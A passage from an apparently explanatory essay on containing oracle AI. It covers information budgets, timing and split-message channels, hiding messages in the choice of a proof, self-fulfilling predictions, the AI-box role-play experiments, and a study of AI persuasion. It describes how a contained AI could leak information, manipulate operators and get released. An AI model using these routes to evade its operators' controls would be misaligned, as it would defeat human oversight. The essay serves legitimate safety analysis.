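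An answer chosen from m possibilities carries log₂ m bits of information, so a 20-bit answer selects one of 2²⁰ (about a million) messages. The table shows how many answers of different kinds it would take to send 25 kilobytes (200,000 bits).

| Form of answer | Bits per answer | Answers needed for 25 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 200,000 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | about 1.6 | about 126,000 |
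| A probability to three figures | about 10 | about 20,000 |
| One of about a million messages | 20 | 10,000 |
| 300 words of ordinary text | about 14,400 | 14 |

The oracle could send 25 kilobytes in 10,000 answers of 20 bits each. That is enough for a small program of about 600 lines at 40 characters a line, twice as long as the Metamath proof checker. Someone would still have to assemble the pieces and run the program. The risk is greater if operators ask for pieces of a program than if they ask 10,000 unrelated questions.

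The timing of an answer can carry information too. If the oracle can choose among 1,024 moments to reply, it can send another 10 bits, so operators should release answers at fixed times. Turchin's limit on the number of uses also caps the total information the oracle can send.

Splitting a question between oracles can defeat a limit on message length. Suppose operators trust any message of up to 5 bits but need the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 messages that are safe alone, but the two together may form a dangerous message. If both oracles would gain from a release, each has a reason to supply its part of that message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if the operators can verify and reward the first half before they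 run the second oracle.

An oracle could spread a dangerous message over many answers, so its reward must depend only on the current answer. Operators can also reset it after each question, which makes long plans harder to carry out.

The budget measures how much information an oracle can send, which may be very different from how much effect its answer has. A single yes or no could decide whether a government approves a drug for millions of people. The low-bandwidth oracle also receives its reward after people have read the answer, so it can increase its reward by making self-fulfilling predictions. If it names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy that share and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it, but this rule excludes many questions about what people will do.

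Operators could combine the two designs. Erasures would remove the intended oracle's reason to manipulate anyone, and the short list would limit the damage if training had produced a different kind of oracle.

### Answers a machine can check

Some long answers leave an AI very little freedom. Suppose operators ask for the prime factors of a large number. A simple program can check that the factors are prime and multiply to the original number, discard any wrong answer, and put the factors in order. There is only one correct list, so the AI can either supply it or fail to. That choice gives the AI at most one bit to influence anyone with, however long the list is, provided that the program releases the result at a fixed time.

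Proofs can be nearly as safe if the operators don't read them. A theorem usually has many proofs, and an AI could hide a message in its choice of one. To avoid this, the operators can let a checker report only whether the proof is valid, as Yudkowsky's set-theory machine would. A correct checker will reject an invalid proof, however persuasive it is. But mathematicians who want to learn from the proof have to read it, and the AI can then choose what they see.

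Programs are harder to use safely because people have to run them. Even a program that provably sorts every list correctly could leak data through its timing, as Arbital's password machine did.

No such checker exists for most advice. People can't quickly verify whether a treatment will be safe over 20 years or a tax reform will reduce poverty. For a choice between research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out than the random one. This gives the oracle a reason to choose well, but it can't screen out bad advice, because people learn the result only after acting on it.

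*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes checking a random sample instead. Operators would ask only questions that people could answer with enough time, and would choose which answers to check only after the oracle had answered every question. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the operators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. But if the oracle gives 100,000 answers and lies in only one, the sample has just a 1% chance of including the lie. A single lie about something important may be enough to cause harm. The method also excludes questions that people could never answer, which may be the ones they most want to ask.

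### The AI-box experiments

The best-known evidence that a boxed AI could persuade someone to release it comes from a role-playing game that Yudkowsky devised in 2002. He played the AI, and someone who thought boxing would work played a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They talked by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first test and $20 in the second if the AI was not released.

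Eliezer Yudkowsky played a contained AI in five tests and persuaded the human gatekeepers to let him out in three, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. *AI-Box Experiment*, a secondary account, reports that he won the first two tests, then one of three more held after people offered him up to $5,000 if he could convince them.

Under the rules Yudkowsky later published, the AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason, or for none. Neither player may reveal anything except the result, because, Yudkowsky explains, sceptics who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them.

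This secrecy also keeps outsiders from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. They might have come to believe that releasing a real AI was right. Or, since no real AI would get out, they might have had a reason that applied only to the game, such as wanting to draw attention to the dangers of AI. There were also only five tests, so even if they had been a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

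Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper released the AI. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes one in which the AI failed to get out and the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. A commenter on the second account said that, with a real AI, they would think overnight and consult other people. The rules forbid this, so the game is a poor guide to what would happen in an organisation where no single person can release the AI.

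### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide much stronger evidence about a milder kind of persuasion. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

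The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points on the scale each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
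| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

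Speed and length seem to explain the AI's lead. It wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

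This gives operators a reason to keep answers short and slow. But the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. A 50-word message also carries over 100 times as many bits as a 20-bit answer, so the experiments don't show how persuasive an AI would be if its answers were limited to a few bits.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, although giving a few pence to charity is a very small sacrifice.

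The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. This fading may not make containment safer, though, because an AI could be released after persuading its operator only once.

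Persuading an operator to break a security rule is much harder than shifting a volunteer's view of a policy. The operator would know that the AI might be trying to manipulate them, could stop the conversation, and might lose their job for giving in. Knowing that they were talking to an AI might not help them resist much by itself, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The study used general-purpose models following a prompt, and a system trained to persuade one particular person might do better.

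Operators can make persuasion less useful to an AI by keeping the people who read its answers away from the controls, and by requiring two people to approve any release. Like other layers of protection, the two people could fail together, because an argument that convinces one may convince the other. The two-person rule also covers only release, so an AI could still affect the outside world from inside its box by persuading its readers to adopt a harmful policy.
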